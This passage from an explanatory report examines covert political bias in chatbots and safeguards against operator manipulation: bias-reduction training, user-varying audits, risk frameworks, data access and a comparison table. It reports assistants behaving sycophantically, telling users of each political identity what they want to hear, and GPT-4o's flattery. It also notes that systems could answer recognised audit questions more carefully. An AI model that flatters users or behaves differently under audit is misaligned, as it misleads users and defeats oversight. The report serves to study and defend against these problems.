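The same researchers then tried to remove the bias through further training. They started with Qwen3-14B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and used about 1,000 prompts. Half of the prompts rewarded the model for helpful answers. The other half rewarded answers that were both balanced and helpful:

reward = balance score × helpfulness score

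An AI judge scored balance by comparing each answer with two examples on the same subject, one slanted left and one slanted right. An answer midway between them scored highest. The formula multiplied the balance score by a usefulness score, so a perfectly balanced but useless answer earned nothing.

| Qwen3-14B | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment consistency | 20.9% | 61.5% |
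| Helpfulness consistency | 51.6% | 95.1% |
| Anthropic's even-handedness test | 82% | 98% |

After training, this small model scored higher than all the leading commercial models on all three measures. The improvement on Anthropic's test is important because the test's requests differ from those used in training. The first two measures are closer to the training because they use the same list of 38 techniques, although a different company's model judged the final results.

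This is good evidence that companies could reduce covert bias cheaply if they wanted to. It does not show that the method works as well on the much larger models behind popular chatbots. With a sentiment score of 61.5 per cent, a lot of uneven treatment remains. An operator could also use the method to create bias, by giving the highest reward to answers close to the left-wing or right-wing example instead of the midpoint.

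### What counts as neutral

Phan and colleagues define fairness as treating matching subjects alike, so the choice of pairs is crucial. They pair affirmative action with meritocracy, empathy with logic, and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez with Marjorie Taylor Greene. Many people on either side would deny that some of these pairs are equivalent. If one politician has made more false statements than the other, accurate descriptions of the two should not sound alike. The researchers' own list of techniques includes false balance, giving equal weight to unequal arguments.

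Under OpenAI's Model Spec, by contrast, the model should give each view attention in proportion to how widely people accept it and how strong the evidence for it is. This avoids treating a fringe theory as equal to an established one. But someone has to judge the evidence, and for ChatGPT that is OpenAI, the operator whose neutrality is in question.

The researchers accept that the midpoint between left and right may not be the position most people would support. They suggest that developers could aim instead for the preferences of a representative citizens' assembly, a standard similar to the one in DeliberationBench. Their pairs cover American and Western politics, where left and right are familiar labels, and a country with six parties would need a different test.

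This dispute makes audits less useful for ranking companies, because each company can choose the definition that favours it. It matters much less for detecting changes. If a chatbot's answers about nuclear power become ten points more favourable overnight, an auditor can ask the company why without knowing what the neutral position is.

### Audits that vary the user

A chatbot can also give different answers to different people. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 conversations with systems from six companies. Scripted users revealed a randomly assigned political identity through small talk, asked about a topic, then pressed twice for a direct answer.

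On abortion, GPT agreed with users of every political identity. Gemma, Google's open model, took no position with any user. Claude took a position with 35 per cent of strongly conservative users and almost nobody else, though it did not simply agree with them. Grok accommodated conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers. By contrast, five of the six systems kept the same position with every user on climate change and Nazism.

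GPT's behaviour conflicts with the Model Spec, which says that the model should generally not take a stance on moral questions. A test that averaged its answers across users might have missed this. Suppose one chatbot gives liberals an answer of 3 on a ten-point scale and conservatives a 7, while another gives everyone a 5. Both average 5, but the first is telling people what they want to hear. Timoneda found that between Grok 3 and Grok 4.3, the model stopped accommodating liberals on abortion but still accommodated conservatives, while its average position stayed flat.

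Longer arguments reveal more sycophancy in AI assistants than direct questions do. Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues tested 13 assistants on 38 topics in Brazilian Portuguese in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026). When a simulated user asked for the assistant's opinion over five messages, the median rate of sycophancy was 50 per cent. When the user argued for one side without asking for an opinion, it was 79 per cent. Timoneda points out that OpenAI's and Anthropic's bias tests use single questions, so they would miss much of this.

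Auditors still have to choose topics and invent users. They would miss a slant on a subject they didn't test, or one that the operator applied only to people with long histories or particular profiles. An operator could also recognise an auditor's repeated questions and answer them more carefully. Auditors could make this harder by varying their wording and using ordinary accounts.

### Company risk frameworks and embedded evaluators

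Large AI companies publish frameworks that list the dangers they test for before releasing a model. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and autonomous AI. In April 2025 the company dropped persuasion from the list and began handling it mainly through its rules on how people may use its products.

Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that this was a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. An unnamed safety researcher at another organisation thought that terms of service were a reasonable way to deal with persuasion, partly because persuasiveness is hard to test before release. Such testing takes thousands of volunteers, but Hackenburg and colleagues have shown that it is possible, and OpenAI can afford it. Terms of service also restrain only OpenAI's customers, not OpenAI.

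Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. Anthropic's framework has focused on weapons and on AI that automates research. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code must assess manipulation even if their own frameworks don't cover it.

Even a framework that tracks manipulation mostly covers the damage malicious people could do with a model. It also shares the code's weaknesses, since the company assesses its own risk, and testing before release can't detect a later change to a prompt.

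Outside evaluators who worked inside the company might catch such a change. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Anthropic committed to embedding evaluators from outside organisations. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The essay was about slowing the development of the most powerful AI, and neither company appears to have said that the evaluators would examine how its chatbots influence users.

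Evaluators would be well placed to do this if the companies let them see system prompts, training rewards and the results of experiments on users. They would also need permission to publish their findings, because otherwise they could report a hidden slant only to the people responsible for it.

### Access to data and the freedom to leave

Tests with invented prompts can't show what happens in millions of real conversations, and outsiders mostly lack the data to study those. European law will give approved researchers some access to ChatGPT's data, but elsewhere OpenAI largely decides who gets access.

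A company could let outside researchers study how its chatbot behaves without letting them read private chats. The researchers would write a classifier, the company would run it on a random sample of chats, and the researchers would receive only the totals. This could reveal a rise in flattery or a change in how the chatbot discusses one political party. An independent auditor would need to check that the sample was random and that the company had run the classifier unaltered. The totals still wouldn't show what users believed or did afterwards.

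Users who notice a slant can protect themselves by switching to a rival that doesn't share it. Switching is easier if they can take their history along, and ChatGPT lets people download their conversations. But a rival may not be able to make good use of the history, and an AI companion's manner depends on the model, which users can't take with them. Moving a detailed personal history also gives the new operator the information the old one had for tailoring answers. The downloaded file is a dated record of old answers that users can compare with new ones, although few would do so.

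### The safeguards applied to the cases

Researchers rather than companies ran the experiments on slanted writing assistants, political persuasion and sponsored books. For those three cases, the table assumes an operator had secretly done the same to its own users.

| Safeguard | Would have prevented | Would have revealed | Would have missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published system prompts | None for certain, though publication might have deterred the cruder instructions | Grok's edits, slanted writing suggestions, political persuasion and hidden book promotion, if the published text was complete | Facebook, Replika, GPT-4o's flattery and Claude's bad advice, which did not come from a written instruction; the effect of Grok's "Explain this post" prompt, which took an experiment to find |
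| Published rules with compliance tests | GPT-4o's flattery, if a test for it could have blocked the release | Claude's bad advice, if the tests included long personal conversations | Facebook and Replika, where a company decision caused the change; the Grok, writing, persuasion and book cases, if the tests left out the product's instructions |
| Change controls | Grok's edits of February and May 2025, if xAI is right that individuals bypassed review | Facebook, Replika and GPT-4o, through public notice of the change | The writing, persuasion and book cases and "Explain this post", if managers approved the instructions; Grok's July failure, if nobody reviewed the old code; Claude's bad advice, which no single change caused |
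| Outside audits | None, because audits usually follow release | "Explain this post", slanted writing suggestions, political persuasion and book promotion, by comparing sides or products; GPT-4o's flattery, by varying the user's opinion | Facebook, whose feeds were private; Replika, where users noticed first; Grok's brief scandals, which ended within hours or days; most of Claude's bad advice, which arose in personal conversations |
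| Risk frameworks and embedded evaluators | Possibly political persuasion, if the framework tracked it and the evaluators could object | Any of the cases, but only if the evaluators' remit covered influence on users | All the others under a remit limited to catastrophic risks |
| Researchers' access to data | None, because analysis comes afterwards | Facebook, GPT-4o's flattery, Claude's bad advice and any lasting slant in answers, suggestions or recommendations | The motive behind any change; emotional harm at Replika that users never mentioned in the app |
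| Switching with one's history | None, though it would have shortened exposure for Replika and GPT-4o users who disliked the changes | Little, unless users compared old and new answers | Facebook, "Explain this post", slanted writing suggestions and book promotion, which few people noticed; GPT-4o's flattery and Claude's bad advice, which many users liked |
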